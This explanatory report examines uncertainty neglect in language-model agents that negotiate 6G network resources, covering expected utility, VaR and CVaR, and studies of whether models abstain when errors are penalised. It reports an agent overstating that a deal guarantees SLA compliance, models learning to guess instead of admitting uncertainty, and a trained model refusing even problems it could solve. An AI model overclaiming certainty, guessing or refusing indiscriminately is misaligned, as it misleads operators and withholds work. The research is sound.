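# Uncertainty neglect in language-model agents, and what it means for autonomous networks

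## What is uncertainty neglect, and why would it matter in a network run by agents?

Uncertainty neglect is the error of treating a single estimate as certain when choosing an action, ignoring how widely the outcome may vary and how bad the rare outcomes are. Mobile-network researchers use the term for a fault they expect in language-model agents, which are language models that choose actions, call software tools and react to the results to pursue a goal.

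Suppose two of these agents divide the radio bandwidth of one base station. One acts for a video service that tolerates a delay of 50 milliseconds, and the other for a service that operates cranes remotely and needs its commands to arrive within 10 milliseconds. The video agent proposes a split, and the crane agent simulates it a hundred times. The delay is 8 milliseconds in 95 runs and 18 in the other five, where the signal weakened. The average is 8.5, which is under 10, so the crane agent accepts. The simulation is sound, so the crane then gets its commands late about one time in twenty. The agent calculated the average correctly, but it based its decision on that number alone, and the five slow runs barely change it.

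The two delay limits come from *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025), which calls uncertainty neglect a critical barrier to trusting agents with 6G, the generation of mobile networks after 5G. A companion work, *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025), prints a log of two agents working on a similar problem, where one sets the radio bandwidth and the other sets the computing power behind it. The computing agent accepts a deal because the predicted delay of 7.27 milliseconds is below its target of 9. It writes that the deal is "guaranteeing SLA compliance", meaning that the network will keep to its promised delay. The deal held, with a delay of 7.19 milliseconds, but a single predicted figure could not guarantee that it would.

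In an earlier exchange in the same log, the computing agent's proposal contains two predictions for the same setting, 10.27 milliseconds (over the limit of 10) and 3.91. The radio agent answers that 3.91 comfortably meets the limit and never mentions the other number. One log cannot show how often agents reason like this.

### Randomness and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the system itself. For example, a base station sends more data per megahertz when the signal is clean than when something blocks it or interferes. In the negotiation paper, Chergui and colleagues let this efficiency vary at random between 5 and 7 bits per second per hertz, so the same bandwidth carries 29% less data at 5 than at 7. Better measurement can't remove this variation, so an operator can only leave a margin for it.

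Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as doubt about whether the prediction is reliable. Suppose engineers fitted the simulation to last year's traffic, and a stadium has since opened beside the mast. The simulation may predict a narrow range of delays that are all wrong. More data does help in this case, and so does handing the decision to a person.

An agent can handle one kind of uncertainty well and still neglect the other. For example, it might study every simulated bad run carefully but never check whether the simulation matches the site. Spare bandwidth compensates for a fading signal, but may do little to help if the model's traffic estimate is off by half.

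In the standard example from the tutorial by Chergui and colleagues, a program that repairs faults receives an alarm with 60% confidence, treats it as certain and takes an all-or-nothing action. If the 60% is accurate, four such alarms in ten are false. Acting on them can still be reasonable. If a restart interrupts service for seconds and a missed fault interrupts it for an hour, restarting makes sense at 60% confidence and even at 20%. The program's mistake is that it never weighs the 40% chance of a false alarm against the disruption from a restart. The tutorial calls this "neglect of probability / uncertainty" and describes the general pattern as an agent that reduces a range of beliefs to one figure, then picks whatever action would be best if that figure were true.

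### The psychology behind the name

The tutorial traces the bias to two classic psychology papers, one by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) on extreme confidence and the other Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge odds using a few rules of thumb, or heuristics, that usually work well but sometimes lead to large, predictable errors.

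Several of Tversky and Kahneman's findings come close to uncertainty neglect. They told students about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, and asked which recorded more days on which over 60% of the babies were boys. The smaller one did, because proportions vary more in small samples. Only 21 of 95 students chose it, and 53 said the two would be about the same. Tversky and Kahneman also reviewed studies in which people gave ranges that should have contained the true value of a quantity 98% of the time. The true value fell outside the range in about 30% of cases. They attributed this partly to anchoring, in which people start from their best guess and adjust too little. Scoring rules that rewarded accuracy did not remove the error.

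They also argued that people underestimate how often complex systems fail, because the small chance of failure in each part pulls their estimate down. If a system has a hundred parts and each fails independently on one day in a hundred, at least one part fails on 63% of days.

The connection to these studies is looser than the citation suggests, though. The people in them estimated uncertainty badly. The crane agent didn't have to estimate it, because the simulation supplied the five bad runs, but it failed to use them in its decision.

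In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) described how people with strong feelings about an outcome focus on it and forget how likely it is. The clearest evidence he reports is an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid some chance of a $20 penalty. The median answer was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance, which is roughly what the odds justify. For a short, painful electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10, a much smaller difference for the same change in odds. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) describes the usual result of this neglect as harmful overreaction to fearsome risks.

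So human "probability neglect" is often the opposite of the fault in the network papers. A frightened person thinks only about the worst case, while the crane agent gives it hardly any weight. Because the names are similar, it is easy to apply evidence about one error to the other and get the direction of the bias wrong. Correcting one error can also produce the other. For example, an agent told to dwell on disasters may hoard bandwidth that another service needs.

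Sunstein does describe a closer match, in which some risks stay "off-screen". People treat a danger below a certain threshold as zero and pay little or nothing to insure against it. In one study, 90% of people who heard that the chance of dying on a car trip was 0.00000025 said they would not wear a seat belt. That seems reasonable for a single trip, but the chance of dying rises to about one in a hundred over 40,000 trips, and a network controller makes the same kind of choice far more often than that.

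### Fourteen biases of network agents

Chergui and colleagues expect fourteen biases in 6G agents, including uncertainty neglect, and their tutorial gives a network example of each.

| Bias | Example in a network agent |
|---|---|
| Confirmation | Looks only at lightly loaded cells when allocating radio capacity |
| Recency or primacy | Diagnoses a fault from the last ten minutes of signal readings |
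| Anchoring | Keeps the default power although a strong signal allows less |
| Availability | Overreacts to three recent resets and ignores the long-term failure rate |
| Authority | Accepts a vendor's performance report without checking local counters |
| Halo effect | Trusts a program on delay because it did well on energy |
| Suggestion | Stops looking for the best allocation because the prompt puts delay first |
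| Groupthink | Drops its own preferred split because other agents favour another |
| Framing | Allocates differently for "20% free" and "80% used" |
| Sunk cost | Defends a costly antenna upgrade that now stands underused |
| Neglect of probability or uncertainty | Treats a 60% alarm as certain |
| Status quo | Leaves settings alone although measurements favour a change |
| Automation | Passes on another program's mistaken fault report unchecked |
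| Survivorship | Learns only from past successes |

The categories overlap, since an agent that takes a simulator's average at face value neglects uncertainty and arguably shows automation bias too. The tutorial suggests that such habits could come from training data, prompt wording, reasoning shortcuts, and the way the agent stores memories and picks tools. These sources are plausible but unmeasured. The tutorial's two experiments deal with anchoring and with temporal and confirmation bias. It defines uncertainty neglect, gives an example and lists remedies, but doesn't test whether language models show it.

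### Slices, promises and simulations

A modern operator can run several virtual networks, called slices, on the same masts and computers. Each slice has its own share of the resources and its own service-level agreement (SLA), which is the operator's promise to customers. In the negotiation paper, the SLA is a maximum delay. One relevant type of slice, enhanced mobile broadband (eMBB), carries high volumes of data, such as video, under loose delay limits. The other, ultra-reliable low-latency communication (URLLC), serves uses like remote control, where a late message may be as bad as a lost one.

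In the set-up of Chergui and colleagues, every request passes through a nearby computer and then over the radio link, and the delays at the two stages add up. The eMBB agent and the URLLC agent share 40 megahertz of bandwidth and 40 gigahertz of computing capacity. They also try to save energy, and each megahertz uses half a watt. This matters because an agent trying to save power trims its share until the predicted delay is close to its limit, where looking at the average delay leads to different decisions from looking at the bad cases. If the agent had bandwidth to spare, it would rarely come near the limit, and it would hardly matter which of the two it looked at.

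Each agent consults a digital twin before it proposes a split. The twin is a simulation of the network where the agent can test an action without touching live equipment. According to Chergui and colleagues, twins range from lightweight models that return results within milliseconds to detailed simulators for thorough checks. A twin that simulates many randomly drawn radio conditions produces a spread of possible delays. Someone then has to decide how much of that spread the agent receives and how the agent uses it.

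Agents in a network have little time to check their decisions. The tutorial assumes an open radio architecture called O-RAN, in which two controllers sit above the base stations. The near-real-time controller runs small programs that handle tasks such as handovers and interference, and the tutorial treats sub-second answers from a language model as fast enough for it. The non-real-time controller sets policy and manages models, and can take minutes or hours. The tutorial assigns heavy checks, such as stress tests in a digital twin, to the slow controller. It puts confidence thresholds and risk buffers, its defences against uncertainty neglect, in the fast one.

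Speed limits the choice of model too. The tutorial used a small, billion-parameter model on a local graphics card to get answers in under a second. The agents in the negotiation paper call a much larger model over the internet, but the paper acknowledges that a real deployment would need a local model.

Rare outcomes also become frequent when an agent acts quickly. An agent that resets a split once a second makes 86,400 choices a day, so an outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance per choice occurs about 86 times a day.

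### How much the network decides for itself

How far a bad estimate can spread depends on who checks it. To describe how work is divided between people and systems, the telecoms industry uses six levels of autonomy from TM Forum, an industry association. TM Forum's *Autonomous Networks* (2019) sets out which tasks people do and which systems do at each level.

| Level | Carrying out changes | Awareness of conditions | Analysis and decision | Setting the goal |
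|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: manual | People | People | People | People |
| 1: assisted | Shared | People | People | People |
| 2: partial autonomy | System | Shared | People | People |
| 3: conditional autonomy | System | System | Shared | People |
| 4: high autonomy | System | System | System | Shared |
| 5: full autonomy | System | System | System | System |

Most of the later levels also differ in how much they cover. In TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024), level 2 networks run parts of themselves under fixed rules. Level 3 networks adjust to changing conditions within certain domains, level 4 networks use predictions to make decisions across several domains, and level 5 networks cover every service over its whole life. The blueprint calls the move from level 3 to level 4 a significant leap. At level 3, machines help people decide and still rely on human oversight, while at level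 4 the network makes the decision. More than a dozen operators have pledged to aim for level 4 in several domains between 2025 and 2027.

The move from level 3 to level 4 matters for uncertainty neglect because it can remove a human check. At level 3, an engineer who reads "average delay 8.5 milliseconds" can ask about the worst runs before approving the split, but at level 4 the split may take effect without anyone asking. The trade outlet Telecoms Tech News points out that a level 4 network still has an operations team and that a person still sets the objective. But an objective such as "keep the delay under 10 milliseconds" does not specify whether the network must meet it on average, in 99 cases out of 100, or in 99,999 out of 100,000. Unless the operator specifies this, the agent chooses, and an agent that habitually decides by averages will use the average.

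The negotiation paper cannot show whether language models neglect uncertainty when they have information about it, because its baseline agent was programmed to rely on averages. Whether such neglect would make a network run by agents less safe is a separate question. A model that tends strongly to rely on averages may do no harm if a fixed rule rejects risky splits. Even a model with perfect judgement will fail if its digital twin gives it only one number, as the twin in the tutorial's log did for each setting it tested.

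## When is it a mistake to decide by the average?

The crane agent calculated its average correctly, but it averaged the wrong quantity. It averaged the delays and then checked whether the result was acceptable. It should have worked out what each possible delay would cost and averaged those costs.

The tutorial by Chergui and colleagues puts the error in a formula. Let a be an action, x the uncertain quantity, U(a, x) the value of the outcome, and E the average over everything x might turn out to be. The neglectful agent picks the action with the highest

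U(a, E[x]),

while a sound agent picks the action with the highest

E[U(a, x)].

The tutorial states the sound rule in terms of losses, so the agent minimises its average loss over everything it doesn't know. This is the same rule with the sign reversed. If the agent's probabilities are right, acting on a point estimate can never do better than this rule on average, and it often does worse.

The two formulas agree when value changes in a straight line with x. If every extra millisecond costs one cent, the average cost is the cost of the average delay. The formulas can give different results when the line bends. *The Flaw of Averages* (Savage, 2002) describes a company that sells a perishable antibiotic. Demand averages 5,000 units a month, so the company stocks 5,000. If demand is 5,000, nothing spoils and there is no shortage. But in a slow month some of the stock spoils, and in a busy one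 the company runs short. Both cost money, so the average cost is above zero even though the cost at average demand is zero.

In a network, the relationship between an uncertain quantity and its effect can be only slightly curved. Delay on a radio link, for example, is roughly proportional to 1/s, where s is the link's spectral efficiency in bits per second per hertz. If s is uniformly distributed between 5 and 7, an agent that uses the average of 6 underestimates the average delay by only about 1%.

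Deciding by the average does more damage under an SLA, because the value drops sharply once the delay passes the promised limit. In *Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks*, Chergui, Carballo González and colleagues (2026) give their agents goals that include a large penalty for any agreement that breaks the limit. Suppose the crane agent's deal saves 2 units of energy and each late command carries a penalty of 100. At the average delay of 8.5 milliseconds nothing is late, so the deal looks worth +2. But 5% of commands are late, which makes the average penalty 5, so the deal is actually worth −3. If the limit were 50 milliseconds, as it is for the video service, every run would be well within it and deciding by the average would do no harm.

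### What a 60% alarm is worth

The tutorial's example of a repair program that treats a 60% alarm as certain has no payoffs, so suppose that a restart gains 10 if the fault is real and costs 30 if it isn't. Leaving things alone is worth 0. A program that treats the alarm as certain values the restart at +10. Its real value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6.

The restart breaks even at 75% confidence. At 90%, its expected value is +6, and the program that ignores uncertainty makes the same choice as one that accounts for it. So testing the program only on strong alarms would not reveal the flaw.

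The example doesn't quite fit the tutorial's formula. If x is 1 for a real fault and 0 for a false alarm, its average is 0.6, and putting 0.6 into the payoffs gives −6, which is correct. The program's error is to round 0.6 up to 1, which makes its point estimate the most likely case instead of the average. The tutorial's broader description of the error, as reducing a range of beliefs to one figure, covers this case too.

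Operations researchers measure the damage by taking the plan that would be best under average conditions, working out how it performs across all the conditions that might occur, and comparing it with the best plan that takes the uncertainty into account. The gap is called the value of the stochastic solution, which *Efficient Stochastic Programming in Julia* (2019) describes as the expected loss from ignoring uncertainty. If the program plans to restart whenever a fault is more likely than not, the gap is 6 at 60% confidence and zero at 90%. Planning with averages certainly takes less computation, and it may be a good choice when the gap is small, as *A Multi-Stage Stochastic Programming Approach to Epidemic Resource Allocation with Equity Considerations* (2021) points out.

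### Ways to measure the bad cases

An agent that looks beyond the average needs some way to summarise the bad outcomes. The value at risk (VaR) at confidence level α is the smallest delay d for which at least a share α of cases have a delay of d or less. Of the crane agent's hundred simulated runs, 95 took 8 milliseconds and five took 18. The VaR is therefore 8 milliseconds at α = 0.95 but jumps to 18 milliseconds at α = 0.96.

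A chance constraint limits how often something may go wrong, for example by requiring the delay to stay within 10 milliseconds in at least 99.999% of cases. This is the same condition as a VaR of at most 10 milliseconds at 0.99999, as Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) explain in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*. It puts no limit on how bad the failures are. If the five slow runs took 1,800 milliseconds each, the VaR at 0.95 would still be 8 milliseconds. The average would rise to 97.6 milliseconds, so in this case even the average would be a better warning.

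Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average over the worst 1 − α fraction of cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced it in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*. For the crane, CVaR is 18 milliseconds at α = 0.95, and it would be 1,800 if the slow runs took that long. CVaR is never lower than VaR at the same level, so an agent that keeps CVaR under a limit also keeps VaR under it. Kondor (2014) adds in *Estimation Error of Expected Shortfall* that CVaR is harder to manipulate than VaR. An agent judged on VaR can meet its target while its rare failures get worse. CVaR doesn't cap the single worst case, though, since four runs at 10 milliseconds and one at 50 also average 18.

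With simulated data, the CVaR can depend on which definition is used. At 0.90, the crane's tail is its ten worst runs, five at 18 milliseconds and five of those at 8, so the CVaR is 13. The formula in the negotiation paper by Chergui and colleagues averages only the delays above the VaR, which would give 18. The two definitions agree when delays vary smoothly, but Sarykalin and colleagues warn that they differ in general.

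Rockafellar and Uryasev also found a way to calculate CVaR without locating the tail beforehand:

CVaR = the minimum over c of { c + E[max(0, X − c)] / (1 − α) }

Here X is the delay and c is a trial threshold. The fraction is the average overshoot beyond c, divided by the probability of the tail. For the crane at 0.90, the best threshold is 8, which gives 8 + 0.5/0.1 = 13. The formula lets a program search for the threshold and the best bandwidth split at the same time. If delay is a convex function of the split, so is CVaR, and any split that is best locally is also best overall, which isn't guaranteed for VaR.

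VaR can also mislead an operator who checks a network one piece at a time. Suppose the computing and radio stages each normally take 4 milliseconds, but each has an independent 4% chance of taking 14. At the 0.95 level, each stage has a VaR of 4, which suggests a total of 8. But at least one stage is slow in 7.8% of cases, so the VaR of the total is 18. Adding the CVaRs errs on the safe side here, since each stage has a CVaR of 12, for a sum of 24, while the CVaR of the total is 18.3.

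Worst-case rules don't need probabilities for the possibilities they guard against. In the tutorial's version, the agent lists several beliefs that might be true, works out the average value of each action under each belief, and picks the action whose lowest average is highest. For the mast beside the new stadium, the list might include last year's traffic and double that amount. This guards against a wrong model, which VaR and CVaR cannot do if the agent calculates them from that same model. But the agent is protected only against what is on its list, and if the list includes very unlikely disasters, it may reserve far more bandwidth than it needs.

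### The same average with different tails

Suppose the delay depends only on the signal, s, and is proportional to 1/s, with s spread evenly between 5 and 7 as in the negotiation paper. This leaves out the queues that build up when traffic nearly fills the link. The average of 1/s is ln(7/5)/2, or 0.168, and its maximum is 1/5, or 0.2. So even an operator who wants to cover the rarest cases has to allow for a delay only about 1.19 times the average.

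Now suppose the delay is exponential, which is a standard model for the time a message spends in a simple queue. Short delays are the most common, and there is no upper limit. The anchoring paper by Chergui and colleagues uses this model in its digital twin, and for it

CVaR = average × (1 − ln(1 − α)).

At a confidence level of 0.99999, this is 1 − ln(0.00001), or about 12.5 times the average.

| | Delay proportional to 1/s | Exponential delay |
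|---|---|---|
| Average | 8 ms | 8 ms |
| Share of cases over 10 ms | 0% | 29% |
| VaR at 0.99999 | 9.5 ms | 92 ms |
| CVaR at 0.99999 | 9.5 ms | 100 ms |
| Highest average that keeps CVaR within 10 ms | 8.4 ms | 0.8 ms |

An agent given only the 8-millisecond average can't tell whether the link never exceeds the promised delay or exceeds it more than a quarter of the time. The last row shows what this means for bandwidth. The agent can let the average rise to 8.4 milliseconds if the delay is bounded, but must keep it to about a tenth of that if the delay is exponential.

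The choice between VaR and CVaR matters much less here than the choice of delay model. In the exponential case, a limit on VaR would allow an average delay of 0.87 milliseconds, compared with 0.80 for CVaR. So an agent that uses CVaR with the wrong delay model can do far worse than one that uses VaR with the right model.

### Four faults that look alike

There are several reasons an agent might take a risk it should have refused. People often group them together as "ignoring uncertainty", but they call for different remedies.

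An agent that uses a point estimate accepts the crane deal because 8.5 milliseconds is below the 10-millisecond limit. It doesn't consider the consequences of a late command, because no command would be late at 8.5 milliseconds.

A risk-neutral agent compares the late commands' expected cost of 5 with the saving of 2 and turns the deal down. If only 1% of commands were late, the expected cost would be 1 and it would accept. The crane's owner might still prefer to give up the saving and avoid the danger. In that case the agent has calculated correctly but applied the wrong attitude to risk.

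An overconfident agent gets the probabilities wrong. It may believe one command in a thousand will be late when the real figure is one in twenty, and accepting the deal is reasonable given that belief.

An agent that ignores the stakes may use good probabilities but apply the same standard everywhere. For example, it might accept any split that is late less than 10% of the time, whether the slice carries video or controls a crane.

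An experimenter can separate these faults by changing one thing at a time.

| Fault | Tail gets worse, average stays the same | Late commands cost more | Agent receives the correct probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a point estimate | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice |
| Risk-neutral for a cautious owner | Refuses once the expected cost exceeds the saving | Refuses once the expected cost exceeds the saving | Still accepts some risks the owner would refuse |
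| Overconfident | May miss the change | Refuses too late | Chooses correctly |
| Ignores the stakes | Refuses once lateness passes a fixed share | Same choice | Applies the same fixed share |

The type of question also affects whether a test can detect uncertainty neglect. In a simple bet for money, value rises in a straight line with the payout, so a risk-neutral agent and one that replaces the payout with its average make identical choices. Telling them apart requires a case where value changes sharply at a threshold, as it does under an SLA. With yes-or-no alarms, a program that rounds 60% up to certainty behaves exactly like one that acts on every alarm above 50% regardless of cost. Experiments on how models choose between gambles therefore measure their attitude to risk better than they measure uncertainty neglect.

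Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of contracts to solve programming tasks, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. They picked the tasks so that each model could solve about half. Every model overestimated its chances, even after seeing itself fail. But given those estimates, the models' decisions were roughly what expected-utility theory recommends, so the problem was largely overconfidence. Such a model needs better estimates of its own ability, which teaching it to respect uncertainty would not provide.

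Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, split the total loss from a model's decision into two parts. The belief loss comes from having the wrong probability, and the "optimization residual" comes from not acting on the probability the model reported. To measure them, they ask the model for a probability and, in a separate prompt, for a decision. They then work out which decision would be best given the model's own probability and which would be best given the true one.

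In the alarm example, a model that reports 80% and restarts has a belief loss of 6 and no residual, because restarting is the right choice at 80%. A model that reports 60% and restarts has no belief loss and a residual of 6. If a model reports 80% but leaves the system alone, its belief loss of 6 and residual of −6 cancel, so a test that checked only the decision would score it as fully correct.

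Sun and colleagues tested this on problems where the model had to infer a probability from a table of examples and then decide under nine cost settings. On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no errors, and neither did Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning. When the probability was harder to infer, the Claude and Gemini models' losses came mainly from wrong beliefs. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 had large residuals even on the simplest problems. When Sun and colleagues gave it the probabilities, GPT-5.5 reliably chose the best action with reasoning, but did so only 87% to 90% of the time without it.

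So a capable model can fail to use a probability it has been given, but in this case the failure depended on whether the model could reason before answering. That is a concern for networks, where agents often have to answer quickly. But the residual doesn't separate all four faults. A model that rounds probabilities and one that ignores costs can both produce it, so the experimenter still has to vary the costs and the spread.

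Decisions alone are even harder to interpret. A program that restarts at 60% may be neglecting uncertainty, or it may believe that a false restart costs 10 instead of 30, which would make restarting correct. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out that different costs can explain the same choice if the beliefs differ, so researchers have to measure beliefs separately. Even then, a mismatch between beliefs and actions is not always a fault. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) argues that strict maximisation may be too demanding a standard, and its tests allow for agents that choose with some randomness or hedge against several possible preferences.

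### When the average is the right guide

The average works well when an agent makes many small, independent decisions whose outcomes add up. Suppose, for example, that each decision uses 10 units of energy on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Over 86,400 decisions in a day, the total averages 864,000 units with a standard deviation of about 1,470, or 0.17% of the total. An operator who pays the daily bill has no reason to care about the spread of a single decision. This is a version of the long-run argument, one of two kinds of argument for expected utility that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*.

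The same reasoning applies to broken promises if each one carries a fixed penalty. At a 5% failure rate, the crane's network would send about 4,320 late commands a day, and the operator could budget for them accurately. To do that, the operator would need the average number of late commands, which can't be calculated from the average delay alone.

Independence is the condition most likely to fail. If a storm weakens every signal in a city, thousands of decisions go wrong together and the errors don't cancel. The stakes also have to be small, because an operator can't make up for a dropped load that injures someone with a million commands that arrived on time.

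Whether a stake is small depends on whose stake it is. According to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), most people are somewhat risk-averse in most circumstances. This suggests at first sight that agents acting for them should be too, though the work leaves the question open. The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives a reason to doubt this in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. If an artificial agent stands in for the company or regulator behind many such agents, it should be risk-neutral in each choice, because across so many similar choices that almost certainly gives better results overall. This reasoning applies to a network operator with ten thousand sites but not to the owner of a single crane. An agent that negotiates for the crane's slice could be working for either of them, and its designers have to decide which.

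### Objections to CVaR as a goal

CVaR depends on the part of the distribution with the least data. At a confidence level of 0.99999, an average of one simulated run in 100,000 falls in the tail. If the delay is exponential and an agent simulates a hundred runs, the slowest will be about 5.2 times the average delay, while the true CVaR is 12.5 times the average. An agent that used its slowest run as the tail estimate would underestimate CVaR by more than half. Sarykalin and colleagues, including Uryasev, who helped invent CVaR, say nobody should rely on it without a good model of the tail. VaR estimates are more stable at the same confidence level, but Sarykalin and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because the two measures describe different parts of the distribution. In a credit example they cite, CVaR at 0.95 equals VaR at 0.99.

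CVaR forecasts are also harder to check than forecasts of an average. Forecasters can score predictions of an average by squared error, which the true average minimises in the long run. No comparable score exists for CVaR alone, and *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) calls this a potential deficiency for forecasting and for testing forecasts against past data. One workaround is to estimate the VaR first and then treat the CVaR as an ordinary average of the cases beyond it.

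A more basic objection is that CVaR may measure the wrong thing. If a command that arrives after 11 milliseconds is as useless as one that arrives after 60, the operator should care only about how many are late. In the crane's original split, five runs in a hundred take 18 milliseconds. In another split, two in a hundred take 60 and the rest take 8. The original has a lower average and a lower CVaR at 0.95 (18 milliseconds against 28.8), but it is late more than twice as often, so a chance constraint is the better goal for this crane. CVaR makes more sense when longer delays do more harm, for example if the load keeps swinging until the next command arrives.

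Simpler protections may also prevent most failures. Han and Zhu (2026), in *RCSP*, simulated a robot crossing a narrow passage among moving obstacles. Their planner scored each possible movement by its progress minus a penalty for the CVaR of the danger, and a separate filter then checked that the robot kept a minimum distance from obstacles. With both, the robot reached its goal in all 60 runs. When the planner used the average danger instead of CVaR but kept the filter, the robot succeeded in 59. With CVaR and no filter, it succeeded in only 11 and collided in 28. A robot among obstacles is very different from a radio network, but in this test the fixed distance limit mattered far more than whether the planner used the average or the tail.

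## Do language models become more careful when errors cost more?

An agent that ignores the stakes takes the same chances whether a mistake would freeze a video or drop a crane's load. Researchers look for this fault by giving language models quizzes in which a wrong answer loses points and the model may decline to answer. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points, and abstaining earns 0. If the model has a chance c of being right, answering earns on average

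c − (1 − c) × λ.

Answering scores zero or more points on average when the model's confidence c is at least λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer, so the model should answer only if it is at least that confident. If the penalty is 10, the threshold is about 91%. At 70% confidence, answering would score 0.7 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 points on average, so the model should abstain.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Confidence needed to answer | Average score from answering at 70% confidence |
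|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.7 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.2 |
| 10 | 91% | −2.3 |
| 100 | 99% | −29.3 |

This test changes only the penalty, λ, while the model's knowledge stays the same. Even an overconfident model should abstain more often as λ rises, unless it is so confident that it would answer at any penalty.

### A penalty of 100 changes almost nothing

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this test on ten models: five commercial, such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and five open, including DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without extended reasoning. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school maths), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of specialist questions on which every model was wrong more than half the time. The researchers stated the scoring rule in the prompt, with a penalty between 0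 and 100, and asked for an answer and a numerical confidence.

As the penalty for errors rose, the share of questions that the models declined stayed nearly flat. They still answered almost every question at λ = 100, where one mistake cancels a hundred right answers. Their stated confidence also stayed flat, which is correct because the penalty for an error doesn't change the chance of making one.

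Wang and colleagues then measured "policy consistency", the share of decisions that matched what the rule prescribes for the confidence the model had just stated. It was high for penalties up to 5, where a fairly confident model should answer most questions anyway, but dropped abruptly at penalties of 10 or more. On Humanity's Last Exam at these higher penalties, GPT-5-mini's decisions matched the rule 26% of the time. GPT-5-nano did worst on the science questions, where 0.5% of its decisions matched. It answered nearly every question with an average stated confidence of 68%, although the rule requires at least 91% confidence to answer.

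A high match is not always a good sign, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest match on Humanity's Last Exam, at 62%, but it was wrong on more than three-quarters of the questions. Its stated confidence averaged 85%, so following the rule often meant answering when it should have declined.

Wang and colleagues also instructed the models to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain if it was too low to risk the penalty. Abstention rates barely changed. The researchers conclude that the models have a deep-seated tendency to answer. This is plausible, but both versions of the prompt also asked the model to "provide your best answer", which a model that follows instructions closely might take as a request to answer.

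### Why a model might learn to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucination to the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks award 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". This is the quiz with λ = 0, where a model should answer no matter how unsure it is. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 tries, scores higher on average than a blank. Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

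The argument is that developers tune their models to do well on these benchmarks, and that this tuning favours guessing. If two models have the same knowledge, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser will score higher on nearly every leaderboard.

A small training experiment supports part of this. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on grade-school maths problems, scoring 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Before training, it solved about 70% of the problems it answered, so on average answering scored better than abstaining only if λ was below 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. After training with a penalty of a quarter of that threshold, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of new problems, compared with at least 99% after training with a penalty of four times the threshold.

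So the penalty used in training can determine how often a model abstains. But the model trained with the large penalty also abstained on every problem it had previously solved in all eight attempts, even though answering those would have earned reward. It had learned to abstain whether or not it could solve the problem.

Accuracy grading also doesn't explain why some models abstain far too often when the prompt offers that option, since it should make models answer too often.

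### More abstention, same response to the stakes

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested Kalai and colleagues' proposed remedy of stating the required confidence in the prompt. Under the scoring rule, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns t, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 has the same effect on the best decision as raising λ from 1 to 9.

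Moon tried this on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each saved at three stages of training. With the rule alone and t at 0.75, the twelve versions abstained on an average of 20% of short factual questions. When Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%.

The models responded to being allowed to abstain and hardly at all to the threshold, so this jump alone doesn't show that they became more careful. With the extra line, raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but lowered it by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. A sentence that allowed the model to say "I don't know" without mentioning a threshold produced 55% abstention.

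Moon also ran larger and different open models, four of which abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the extra line. Raising the threshold increased their abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points, although they had more room to increase than the models that already abstained on 93% of questions at t = 0.5.

Moon also checked individual questions. A model whose confidence in its answer stays fixed should never decline a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, the twelve versions did this across five thresholds on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one version did it on 40%. Some of these reversals could be noise, or the wording of the threshold may have changed the model's confidence.

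The models might have failed because they couldn't estimate their own chances of being correct. To test this, Moon gave each model its own earlier answer, the probability that it was correct and the threshold, then asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. The twelve versions averaged 0.037 on Moon's scale, where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

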